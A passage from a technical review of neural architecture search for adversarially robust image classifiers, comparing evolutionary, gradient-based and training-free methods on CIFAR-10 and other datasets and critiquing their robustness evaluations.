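The simplest way to search for both clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ is to combine them into one score, $wC + (1-w)R$, where $w$ is a weight chosen in advance. The alternative is to keep the set of architectures that no other architecture dominates, called the Pareto front. One architecture dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a set lets users choose among several trade-offs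 without fixing a weight beforehand.

Three networks from a search described below show the difference. Their clean accuracies are 86.0%, 85.8% and 85.6%, and their accuracies under PGD-20 are 52.1%, 52.5% and 53.1%, so none dominates another. The first has the highest weighted score if $w$ is above 0.71, and the third does if $w$ is below that. The middle one never has the highest score, because on a plot of the two accuracies it lies below the straight line between the others. A Pareto search would keep all three, but someone would still have to choose among them.

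Evolutionary searches suit this approach because they work with a population of candidates. The most common method, NSGA-II, sorts the population into layers. The top layer contains the non-dominated candidates, the next contains those that would be non-dominated if the top layer were removed, and so on. NSGA-II fills the next generation from the top layer down. If only part of a layer fits, it picks the candidates with few close neighbours, which keeps the front spread out.

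### Evolution against stored attacks

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, scored each candidate architecture by adding its clean accuracy to its accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial images. Each image had already fooled one of four other systems, such as a ResNet or an adversarially trained ResNet. Testing a candidate on stored images takes far less computation than running new attacks against it. More than half of the images came from attacks that change only a few pixels, but by any amount, so the results aren't comparable with those at a budget of 8/255.

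The search began with 25 random architectures and mutated their layers, blocks and connections. A new architecture could replace only the existing one most similar to it, which kept the population diverse. The candidates received standard training. The final network correctly classified 82% of clean test images and 58% of the stored adversarial images.

Kotyan and Vargas also ran two existing search methods with the combined score as the objective. SMASH found a network with 77% clean accuracy and 18% accuracy on the stored images, and DeepArchitect found one with 75% and 25%. When the two methods had searched for clean accuracy alone, their networks had reached 96% and 89%. The low accuracy on the stored images shows that those images fool unrelated networks, so the 58% score reflects a real difference.

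The result is still weak evidence of robustness. Kotyan and Vargas used the same images to select architectures and to measure the search's success, and they did not attack the evolved network directly. Their claim that the network rivals adversarial training therefore has little support. PGD reduces the accuracy of other networks with ordinary training to nearly zero, and the experiment does not rule out the same outcome for this one.

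### A bi-fidelity search, 2022

In *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022) kept clean and robust error as separate objectives. Their earlier method trained every candidate. The new one combines low-compute evaluations, high-compute evaluations and a surrogate, which is a small model that predicts a candidate's score from its architecture. It uses the same search space as Ning and colleagues, with four kinds of block and 56 choices among four operations.

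1. Train one supernet adversarially with seven-step PGD.
2. Draw 200 architectures and evaluate each with inherited weights on all 10,000 validation images. This is the costly evaluation.
3. Fit the surrogate to predict the average of clean and adversarial error from these 200 results.
4. Run NSGA-II with a population of 100. Each candidate gets a cheap evaluation on a fifth of the validation images, which yields its clean and adversarial error. The surrogate's prediction serves as a third objective.
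5. Every 20 generations, give ten candidates the costly evaluation and refit the surrogate.
6. After three days, evaluate all the non-dominated candidates on the full validation set, and train those that remain non-dominated from scratch.

To save more time, the search uses FGSM in place of seven-step PGD.

Fast and slow evaluations differ only in the number of images. At an accuracy of 55%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000. Using more images reduces this error but can't correct the supernet's bias towards some architectures, because both evaluations use its shared weights.

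The search ended with 13 non-dominated candidates when it used only low-compute evaluations, and with 43 or 91 when it also used a surrogate, depending on the type. Part of this increase is automatic, because a candidate is harder to dominate when it has to lead on only one of three objectives. After the compute-intensive evaluation, four candidates remained from the search without a surrogate and eight from each search with one.

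Full training gives a better comparison. The table averages the published results for each group of finalists.

| Network | Operations (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1,110 | 83.9% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| RobNet-free | 1,560 | 82.8% | 52.7% | 52.6% |
| MSRobNet-1560 | 1,588 | 84.8% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| Cheap evaluation only, average of 4 | 1,467 | 85.0% | 52.4% | 52.0% |
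| With surrogate (radial basis functions), average of 8 | 1,437 | 85.6% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| With surrogate (small neural network), average of 8 | 1,634 | 85.5% | 52.6% | 52.1% |

The surrogate raised clean accuracy by about half a point and accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.2 points. The finalists were more accurate than MSRobNet-1560 on clean images and slightly less robust, although Ning and colleagues had trained eight supernets to find that network.

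Of the 16 finalists found with a surrogate, only three, the networks in the example above, were still non-dominated on clean and PGD-20 accuracy after full training. They differ by at most 0.4 points in clean accuracy and one point in robust accuracy, about as much as repeated training runs of one network can differ, so there was little trade-off left to explore. The experiments don't include fully trained random architectures from the same space, which could have shown how much the search itself contributed.

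Liu, Cheng and Jin trained six of the finalists on other datasets and describe them as consistently more robust than hand-designed networks, but on CIFAR-100 five of the six scored below ResNet-18 under PGD-20, at 28.6% to 29.5% against 29.9%. On SVHN, one finalist scored 73.7% under PGD-20, 14 points above RobNet-free. Its accuracy fell from 85.7% with seven attack steps to 66.3% with 100, so the PGD-20 score overstates its robustness. Liu, Cheng and Jin did not run AutoAttack.

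### NERO-Net: evolution without adversarial training, 2026

Most later searches train their candidates or supernets adversarially. *NERO-Net* (March 2026) returns to ordinary training during the search, as in Kotyan and Vargas's work, but attacks each candidate directly. Its fitness score is

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \cdot A}{C + \beta^2 A},$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM. With $\beta = 4$, the score favours clean accuracy. For the best network found, with $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, the score was 0.798. Near that point, one more point of clean accuracy raises it 2.3 times as much as one more point of $A$.

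The search used FGSM because PGD would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving evolution with nothing to select on. It scored candidates on clean accuracy alone until the population's average reached 80%. It also penalized candidates that put more than 90% of images in one class, because such a network classifies few clean images correctly but may still get those few right under attack, which gives it a high $A$.

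Each of the five runs started from NSGA-Net and lasted 100 generations, with one parent and four offspring per generation. Mutations could add, copy or remove layers and let a layer skip its immediate predecessor. Each candidate trained for 10 to 30 minutes. The winning network has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 3.4 million for NSGA-Net.

The researchers then trained each network in full ten times. Their main table covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The figures below cover all test images, as is usual in this field, and some are calculated from the published averages.

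| Test | NSGA-Net, ordinary training | NERO-Net, ordinary training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training | NERO-Net, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.6% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| PGD-20 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 40.0% | 34.0% |

After ordinary training, NERO-Net beat the network it had evolved from by seven points under FGSM, the attack used to guide its evolution, but both networks failed under PGD. After adversarial training, NERO-Net was six points less robust than the original network. The abstract gives its overall accuracy under AutoAttack as 40%, but that figure excludes the images it misclassified without any attack.

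The paper suggests that NERO-Net, with eight times as many parameters, needs more training and different settings. It may, since the ranking of networks can change with the training recipe. But the result is also consistent with evidence that FGSM accuracy after ordinary training predicts robustness poorly, although it did predict the overall ranking in Wu and colleagues' small search space.

The order reversed when the attack was limited by the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with adversarially trained NERO-Net at about 60% accuracy and NSGA-Net at about 52%. This test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, though the other two had barely changed the results in the $\ell_\infty$ tests. Neither network had trained on such perturbations, so NERO-Net seems to generalize better to them. Testing a random architecture of the same size, trained the same way, would show whether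 the advantage comes from the evolutionary search or from the extra parameters.

### Adding robustness to a gradient search

A differentiable search usually has to combine its goals into one loss. Mok and colleagues had found that choosing operations by an adversarial loss alone made DARTS cells worse, but a loss that also rewards clean accuracy might still work. In *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) added a term to the ordinary DARTS loss that penalizes any difference between the supernet's outputs on a clean image and on an altered copy. Their method, RNAS, is unrelated to Qian and colleagues' method of the same name.

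One version, RNAS-max, finds the altered copy with ten PGD steps. The other, RNAS-uniform, adds random noise within the same limits, which needs almost no extra computation. After adversarial training, RNAS-max had 86.30% clean accuracy and 52.65% accuracy under PGD-20. RNAS-uniform had 85.42% and 47.52%, and its accuracy under attack was three points lower than that of plain DARTS.

Random noise fails because it is much weaker than an attack, so a supernet can be insensitive to noise and still have no resistance to an attacker. In a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs with weights of equal size, an attacker shifts every input in the harmful direction. Uniform noise shifts the inputs in random directions, so the effects mostly cancel out and the sum typically moves only $1/\sqrt{3 \times 3072}$, or 1/96, as much.

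Zhu and colleagues report that RNAS-max is the most robust network in their comparison, but they leave out AdvRush. Their figures for six other networks exactly match those in the AdvRush paper, where AdvRush has higher clean and PGD-20 accuracy than they report for RNAS-max. Zhu and colleagues also did not test with AutoAttack or repeat their search.

Neural architecture dilation, or NADAR (2021), starts from a backbone network that is already accurate on clean images, then searches for extra structure to attach to it that adds the most robustness with the least loss of clean accuracy. "Dilation" refers to this added structure, not to dilated convolutions. In the comparison in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, NADAR had 86.23% clean accuracy and 50.44% accuracy under AutoAttack with 4.4 million parameters. That comparison doesn't include the backbone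 alone or a backbone widened to the same size, so it can't show whether the searched structure was better than adding channels.

### ARNAS: different cells at different depths

The same 2024 paper introduces ARNAS, which changes both the search space and the gradient step. Huang, Wang and colleagues had found that depth and width affect robustness differently in different parts of a network. DARTS can't account for these differences because it repeats one normal cell throughout the network. ARNAS searches for two normal cells, one for the first two thirds of the network and one for the last third. The reduction cells are at the usual one-third and two-thirds points.

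The paper calls the earlier design the Accurate Cell and the later one the Robust Cell. The names come from the operations the search chose; the objective does not assign the cells separate roles. In the 40 best architectures from four searches, the earlier cells mostly used separable convolutions, with some identity connections. The later cells mostly used dilated convolutions and had no identity connections.

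ARNAS also differs from DARTS-style networks in doubling the number of channels only at the first reduction cell, instead of at each one. This changes the channel ratio from 1-2-4 to 1-2-2, giving 64, 128 and 128 channels in the final network.

| Cell placement | Channel ratio | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design throughout | 1-2-4 | 83.16% | 51.82% |
| Separate design in the last third | 1-2-4 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
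| Separate design in the last third | 1-2-3 | 83.04% | 53.03% |
| Separate design in the last third | 1-2-2 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
| Separate design in the first third | 1-2-2 | 81.71% | 52.51% |
| Separate design in the middle third | 1-2-2 | 80.36% | 50.74% |

With the usual channel ratio, a separate design for the last third added only half a point under PGD-20 and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Changing the ratio to 1-2-2 then added 3.5 points. Using different cells at different depths, the paper's main idea, therefore seems to matter less than the number of channels. The table lacks a row for a single cell design with a 1-2-2 ratio, which would settle this. The low scores for the other placements suggest that placement can matter, but each row comes from a separate search, and DARTS-style searches give erratic results.

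The channel ratio also affects computation. A cell's weights grow roughly with the square of its channels, so the three stages hold weights in the proportion 1:4:16 under 1-2-4 and 1:4:4 under 1-2-2. A convolution uses each weight at 1,024, 256 or 64 positions, depending on the stage, which averages 146 uses per weight under 1-2-4 and 256 under 1-2-2, or 1.75 times as many. The published figures are close to this ratio, with 282 operations per parameter for ARNAS and 159 for AdvRush.

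ARNAS and WRN-34-R thus apply much the same remedy, a smaller last stage and more computation in the earlier ones. The dilated convolutions in ARNAS's later cells also help shrink the end of the network, since they have fewer weights than DARTS's doubled separable convolutions.

### A gradient step that lowers both losses

ARNAS trains the supernet's weights on adversarial examples and updates the architecture parameters to lower both the clean and the adversarial validation loss. Let $\theta$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $\bar\theta$ be 0.1 times the gradient of the adversarial loss. A step against the sum of the two can lower one loss while raising the other. For example, if $\theta = (3, 0)$ and $\bar\theta = (-1, 1)$, the sum is $(2, 1)$. A small step against it lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, because $(2,1)\cdot(-1,1) = -1$.

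The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead takes the shortest vector of the form $\gamma\theta + (1-\gamma)\bar\theta$, with

$$\gamma = \frac{(\bar\theta - \theta)^\top \bar\theta}{\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, $\gamma = 5/17$ and the vector is about $(0.18, 0.71)$. Its product with both gradients is 0.53, so a small step lowers both losses at the same rate. If no direction lowers both, the shortest vector is zero and the search stops there.

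This method tends to follow the shorter gradient. If $\theta = (3,0)$ and $\bar\theta = (0.2, 0.1)$, then $\gamma = 0$ and the clean loss has no effect on the step. The coefficient of 0.1 can therefore push the search towards robustness, although in an ordinary sum it would favour clean accuracy.

Replacing a fixed sum with MGDA in the ARNAS search space raised clean accuracy from 85.04% to 85.92%, and the paper also reports a gain in robustness. The comparison used only one network per method, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

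### ARNAS on CIFAR-10

The ARNAS comparison uses 200 epochs of seven-step PGD training.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | – | 85.95% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| P-DARTS | 3.4 | 551 | 85.37% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| DSRNA | 2.0 | 336 | 80.93% | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 5.2 | 794 | 90.64% | 50.51% | 16.03% |
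| AdvRush | 4.2 | 669 | 85.59% | 52.76% | 49.28% |
| NADAR | 4.4 | 700 | 86.23% | 53.43% | 50.44% |
| ARNAS | 4.5 | 1,270 | 85.92% | 55.87% | 52.66% |

Under AutoAttack, ARNAS leads NADAR by 2.2 points and AdvRush by 3.4, or by 2.6 using AdvRush's own published figure of 50.05%. This is the largest gain of any differentiable search tested in this way, but ARNAS also needs nearly twice as many operations as AdvRush. Widening AdvRush to 1,270 million operations would make the comparison fairer.

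ABanditNAS-10 came from a search that gradually drops unpromising operations. Its accuracy was close to DenseNet-121's under PGD-20 but fell to 16% under AutoAttack, so a table comparing robust accuracy should include AutoAttack.

The ARNAS paper compares its network on CIFAR-10 with two hand-designed ones, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. Their scores are the same as in the AdvRush paper, where the long training schedule probably lowered both. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained without extra data is almost as robust as ARNAS. The ARNAS paper lists ResNet-18 at only 38 million operations, which would mean that ARNAS needs 34 times as much computation. Ning and colleagues count 1,110 million for the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, so the two networks need similar amounts.

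### Does ARNAS transfer to harder datasets?

Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that searched networks fall behind hand-designed ones as tasks get harder. The ARNAS paper reports training the cells from its CIFAR-10 search on three other datasets, and argues that its results overturn this conclusion.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 55.57% | 26.03% | 21.44% |
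| CIFAR-100 | P-DARTS | 58.41% | 30.35% | 25.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | ARNAS | 58.18% | 32.60% | 29.54% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 92.06% | 88.73% | 69.51% |
| SVHN | P-DARTS | 95.10% | 93.01% | 89.58% |
| SVHN | ARNAS | 95.84% | 94.43% | 92.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-34-12 | 52.10% | 27.82% | 24.83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | P-DARTS | 45.94% | 24.36% | 22.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ARNAS | 54.18% | 50.00% | 21.49% |

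The claim rests mainly on Tiny-ImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets, where ARNAS kept 50% accuracy under FGSM. But PGD-20 reduced its accuracy to 21.49%, the lowest of the three networks. The 28-point gap between the one-step and 20-step attacks is a sign of a strongly curved loss rather than robustness. WideResNet-34-12, the only strong hand-designed baseline in these tests, beat ARNAS by 3.3 points under PGD-20. The results may still support a different claim, that ARNAS is the better choice for a given number of parameters, because WideResNet-34-12 is a much larger network.

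On CIFAR-100, ARNAS easily beat the ResNet-18 in the table. But the ResNet-18 in Liu, Cheng and Jin's comparison had 59.2% clean accuracy and 29.9% under PGD-20, slightly better than ARNAS on both. AdvRush had also reached 30.15% on this dataset. SVHN is an easier task than CIFAR-10 in this setting, and results on it are little evidence about harder tasks. None of these transfer evaluations include AutoAttack. The results therefore don't overturn Devaguptapu and colleagues' conclusion.

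### Several attack strengths, and networks of many sizes

NERO-Net outperformed NSGA-Net under one kind of attack and did worse under another, so a search at a single attack strength may pick a network that does poorly under other attacks. Wsr-NAS (2023) searches for architectures that are robust at several attack strengths at once. The natural control would be to run the same search at a single strength and attack both resulting networks across the whole range. LRNAS (2024), another differentiable search, looks for small, robust networks. Searched cells have looked best in small networks, but a convincing test would also include a modern hand-designed network narrowed to the same size and trained equally well.

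Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, start from a large WideResNet and shrink it. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a description of this "teacher" network, the dataset, the strength of the attack and the computation budget. For each of the three stages, it chooses how much depth and width to keep and whether to use RobustResNet's block. If the compressed network stays within the budget, the reward is

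$$C(2-C)\, \frac{A_{\text{compressed}}}{A_{\text{teacher}}},$$

where $C$ is the compression ratio and each $A$ is a robust accuracy. Removing half the network while keeping the teacher's robust accuracy earns 0.75. The agent first practises on a mixture of datasets, teachers and attacks, and then adapts to the target task.

During the search, each compressed network trains for only five epochs and is scored on 256 images. At 50% accuracy, a score from that many images has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the agent learns from a very noisy signal.

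At about five billion operations, the compressed network scored 57.66% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.42% for RobustResNet-A1. According to the experimental settings, however, the compressed networks were tested on images perturbed to attack the teacher, and such transferred attacks are weaker than direct ones.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the attacks did not work as intended. When Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the network's accuracy under PGD-20 fell only from 61.05% to 60.15%. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a much smaller increase in the budget lowered one cell's accuracy by 13 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the compressed network scored nearly six points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, although AutoAttack should be the stricter test. The most important control is therefore a direct AutoAttack on the compressed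 network. The paper compares the agent only with pruning and with an agent that had no practice phase, so a comparison with randomly compressed networks would also help.

*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) is meant for devices with different computing power. It trains one network containing more than $10^{19}$ smaller "students" that share weights and can be used without retraining. It first trains the largest version of the network adversarially, then uses it as a teacher whose predictions the students learn to reproduce on both clean and perturbed images.

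ProARD trains student networks of different sizes in stages. It first varies only width (or filter size, in its MobileNet version), then depth as well, and finally the number of channels inside each block. Among students of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised the best clean accuracy by 13 points and the best robust accuracy by 14, compared with sampling students of all sizes at random from the start. The order in which a supernet trains its candidates can evidently affect accuracy more than the architectural differences that a search tries to find.

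To choose a student network, Mousavi and colleagues measured the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 candidates and trained a small network to predict both for the rest. The predictions were typically off by about 0.7 points. The team then used NSGA-II to search for the best predicted trade-off between the two accuracies within a limit on operations.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
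|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, trained separately | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProARD student, ResNet type | 87.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3, trained separately | 81.2% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProARD student, MobileNet type | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, trained separately | 55.3% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProARD student, ResNet type | 60.1% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3, trained separately | 54.9% | 28.7% |
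| CIFAR-100 | ProARD student, MobileNet type | 55.3% | 27.8% |

The separately trained networks in the table also learned from a robust teacher, a WideResNet. ProARD's students were slightly more robust than these networks on CIFAR-10 and slightly less robust on CIFAR-100, so they roughly match separate training without a new training run for each device. The experiments used only the FGSM and PGD-20 attacks. The chosen students also weren't retrained from scratch, so it's unclear whether the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the architecture or from the way the shared weights were trained.

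## What the searches cost, and search without training, 2023–2026

Published searches for robust architectures took between less than half an hour and about eight GPU days. A GPU day is one graphics processor running for 24 hours, so the same search takes fewer GPU days on a faster processor. The published figures come from several kinds of processor, so small differences between them are meaningless.

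### Search costs in GPU days

Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023) timed several searches on an RTX 3090 for *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*. Feng and colleagues list times for other searches in GPU days on an older RTX 2080 Ti, but some of these figures may come from the original papers and have been measured on other hardware.

| Search | Year | GPU days | Hardware | What the figure covers |
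|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet | 2019 | 3.2 | RTX 3090 | Rerun of the search |
| RACL | 2020 | 0.5 | RTX 2080 Ti | Search |
| DSRNA | 2021 | 0.4 | RTX 2080 Ti | Search |
| AdvRush | 2021 | 0.7 | RTX 2080 Ti | Search |
| AdvRush | 2021 | 2.9 | RTX 3090 | Rerun of the search |
| NADAR | 2021 | 0.5 | RTX 2080 Ti | Search |
| Bi-fidelity evolution | 2022 | 3 days' running time | – | Search up to the final evaluation |
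| Wsr-NAS | 2023 | 4.0 | RTX 2080 Ti | Search |
| CRoZe | 2023 | 0.2 | RTX 3090 | Scoring 5,000 untrained networks |
| Feng and colleagues' proxy | 2025 | 0.017 | RTX 2080 Ti | Scoring 1,000 untrained networks |
| TRNAS | 2025 | 0.02 | RTX 4090 | Scoring about 1,000 untrained networks |
| NERO-Net | 2026 | 2.8–8.3 | – | Estimate for one run: 400 candidates at 10 to 30 minutes each |

Guo and colleagues did not report how long the search for RobNet took. Feng and colleagues estimate more than 3.3 GPU days, close to the 3.2 that Ha and colleagues measured. RobNet's search took 33 times as long as that of PC-DARTS, which searches for clean accuracy. RACL and DSRNA avoid attacks during the search, and each search took half a day or less.

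The two search times for AdvRush differ by a factor of four, and the slower run used the newer processor. Ha and colleagues describe AdvRush as training its supernet adversarially, which the published method doesn't do. If they ran it that way, their claim that CRoZe needs 14.7 times less search time than AdvRush overstates CRoZe's advantage.

### The cost of training the networks

None of these figures includes adversarially training the chosen network from scratch. The best public data on how long that takes come from Wu and colleagues, who used 107,000 GPU hours on T4 processors for about 58,000 runs, an average of 1.84 hours per run.

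At this rate, a random search that trains 150 candidates would take 276 GPU hours, or 11.5 GPU days, nearly three times as long as the slowest differentiable search in the table. A random search over DARTS networks would take much longer, because they are larger and usually train for at least twice as many epochs.

Feng and colleagues' entire search took 25 minutes, less than a quarter of the time for one of these small training runs. Speeding up such a short search hardly changes the total time, because the final network still needs adversarial training. A faster score is useful mainly for repeating the search many times or examining far more candidates.

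The choice of architecture can also increase the compute needed for training. *Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that training NADAR's network on Tiny-ImageNet took roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as many GPU days as training its baselines, which used a ResNet-50. A shorter training schedule might save more compute than a faster search. According to the supplement to TRNAS, a 2025 search, robustness on Tiny-ImageNet usually peaks around epoch 65 of 90, soon after the second cut in the learning rate.

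### Scoring untrained networks

A zero-cost proxy is a score that predicts from an untrained network how well it would do after training. Computing one often takes less than five seconds, according to White and colleagues, who also warn that proxies may be unreliable in large search spaces. Most were designed to predict clean accuracy:

- NASWOT records which ReLUs each image switches on. Two images that switch on nearly the same set are harder for the network to tell apart.
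- GradNorm adds up the sizes of the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights.
- SynFlow uses products of the absolute values of the weights, and needs no images.

An accurate and robust network must respond differently to different images but in the same way to an image and its perturbed copy. Ha and colleagues object that NASWOT gives higher scores to networks with the first property, while robustness requires the second. But a measure of consistency alone would give a perfect score to a network that produces the same output for every input.

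### CRoZe: agreement between two copies of a network

CRoZe, the proxy that Ha and colleagues introduced, compares an untrained network with a slightly altered copy:

1. Shift the copy's weights in the direction that raises the loss, by an amount proportional to the size of each layer's weights.
2. Perturb a batch of images with FGSM, using the copy's gradients.
3. Give the clean images to the original and the perturbed ones to the copy, and compare their features in each layer.
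4. Compare the two networks' gradients, and their weights after one training step.

With $z_m$, $g_m$ and $\theta_m$ for the features, gradients and updated weights of layer $m$, and $r$ for the copy, the score is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(1+\cos(z_m, z_m^r)\big)\big(1+\cos(\theta_m, \theta_m^r)\big)\,\big|\cos(g_m, g_m^r)\big| .$$

A layer with cosines of 0.8 for the features, 0.99 for the weights and 0.5 for the gradients contributes $1.8 \times 1.99 \times 0.5 = 1.79$ to the score. CRoZe relies on the assumption that agreement at this stage predicts agreement after training. Ha and colleagues tested this on 300 networks and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the scores before and after full training. This correlation is evidence that the score is stable, but not that it measures robustness.

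The formula sums the layers' scores instead of averaging them, and none can be negative, so a network with more layers tends to score higher even if its gradients agree no better. The absolute value also gives the maximum score to gradients that point in exactly opposite directions, although a step that helps on clean images would then hurt on perturbed ones.

To test CRoZe on adversarially trained networks, Ha and colleagues trained 500 random networks from the NAS-Bench-201 space. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score and the measured accuracy.

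| Score | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 0.670 | 0.418 | 0.365 |
| Parameter count | 0.678 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| NASWOT | 0.600 | 0.381 | 0.280 |
| GradNorm | 0.659 | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| SynFlow | 0.635 | 0.420 | 0.383 |
| CRoZe | 0.723 | 0.501 | 0.458 |

CRoZe's correlation is 0.07 higher than parameter count's under PGD and 0.08 higher under AutoAttack. With 500 networks, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is probably real but small. Some of the difference may come from counting layers.

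All the scores predict clean accuracy much better than robust accuracy, which is surprising given how closely the two agree in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. If clean and robust accuracy had the same correlation of 0.985 in Ha and colleagues' sample, a score with a correlation of 0.723 with clean accuracy would need one of at least 0.59 with PGD accuracy. The clean and robust rankings in that sample must therefore differ more than in the benchmark, perhaps because of how Ha and colleagues trained or attacked the networks.

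### CRoZe against searches for clean accuracy

Ha and colleagues then used CRoZe to choose one of 5,000 DARTS networks, and adversarially trained it and the networks from six other searches. DrNAS, like PC-DARTS, is a differentiable search for clean accuracy.

| Search | Search time (GPU hours) | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-DARTS | 2.3 | 3.6 | 86.02% | 52.16% | 48.82% |
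| DrNAS | 13.0 | 4.1 | 86.45% | 54.66% | 52.40% |
| RobNet | 76.1 | 5.4 | 80.53% | 50.62% | 46.34% |
| AdvRush | 69.8 | 4.2 | 85.98% | 53.89% | 51.88% |
| GradNorm | 2.7 | 4.7 | 81.61% | 49.86% | 46.69% |
| SynFlow | 2.8 | 5.1 | 77.08% | 45.95% | 42.45% |
| CRoZe | 4.7 | 5.5 | 84.28% | 52.17% | 48.14% |

CRoZe beat the two other training-free scores. But PC-DARTS, which trains a supernet and does not consider robustness, found a network slightly more robust under AutoAttack than CRoZe's in half the time. DrNAS beat CRoZe by 4.3 points.

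The paper nevertheless reports the highest average robustness for CRoZe, at 55.94% compared with 55.80% for DrNAS. This average covers five attacks of very different strength. SPSA hardly worked, leaving PC-DARTS at 86.00%, almost exactly its clean accuracy. C&W accounts for CRoZe's lead, since it reduced DrNAS to 6.44% but CRoZe only to 19.13%. Both results are far below those under AutoAttack, which suggests that C&W used a larger budget.

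### The neural tangent kernel

Several other proxies come from the theory of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how training on one image affects a network's output on another. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$, the kernel is the dot product of two gradients of the output $f$ with respect to the weights:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j) .$$

If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, a training step that raises the output for one image also raises it for the other. This makes learning difficult when the images belong to different classes.

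Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is $s$. The kernel matrix $K$ has ones on its diagonal and $s$ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are $1+s$ and $1-s$. The smaller one, $1-s$, measures how easily the network can learn to separate the two images. It is 0.5 if $s = 0.5$, but 0.1 if $s = 0.9$.

For ordinary training on $N$ images with labels $y$ of +1 or −1, the theory gives an upper bound on the test error that grows with

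$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{N}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. In the example, with opposite labels, $y^\top K^{-1} y$ equals $2/(1-s)$, which is 4 for $s = 0.5$ and 20 for $s = 0.9$. The bound is therefore about 2.2 times as large for the second network.

Wu and colleagues extended this result to training on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. If all the examples are adversarial, the bound on clean error depends on the kernel of the attacked images, and the bound on robust error depends on the kernel of images attacked twice. Roughly speaking, the proof treats an attacked image as the starting point, and adversarial training then attacks it again. A search for robust networks should therefore compute the kernel on perturbed images rather than clean ones.

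The theorem applies to very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this setting can't fully explain how practical networks succeed. The theorem covers the choice of activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes. It gives only an upper bound, so a network with a worse bound may still be more robust.

### How well kernel scores predict robustness

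Wu and colleagues found on their benchmark that kernels computed on attacked images correlated notably better with measured accuracy after adversarial training than the kernel computed on clean images did, as the theory suggests. Kernels computed with FGSM generally did better than those computed with PGD, and they require less computation.

To save computation, Wu and colleagues replaced the smallest eigenvalue in these scores with the Frobenius norm of the matrix. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it mostly reflects the largest ones. In the two-image example, it is 1.58 for $s = 0.5$ and 1.90 for $s = 0.9$, so the network with the smaller minimum eigenvalue gets the higher score. The norm also rises if all the gradients grow, which can happen when a network has more weights. A good correlation for this score is therefore weak support for the theorem.

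In actual searches, the kernel methods KNAS and EigenNAS did about as well as random search with 150 trained candidates. Training those candidates would take 11.5 GPU days, so the kernel methods save compute, but this result doesn't show that a kernel can pick out the best cells.

### A bound on adversarial loss from the initial weights

The proxy that Feng and colleagues published in 2025 combines the kernel with the curvature measure from AdvRush and needs no adversarial examples. The theory of very wide networks gives a bound on the training loss after time $t$:

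$$\text{loss}_t \leq e^{-\lambda_{\min} t}\, \text{loss}_0 ,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. Applying this bound to attacked images would require attacks to compute both the kernel and the initial loss. Feng and colleagues therefore replace the initial adversarial loss with curvature, and the eigenvalue for attacked images with minus the eigenvalue for clean ones. They estimate the latter by the average entry $\bar k$ of the kernel matrix. The resulting score, which is higher for networks predicted to be more robust, is

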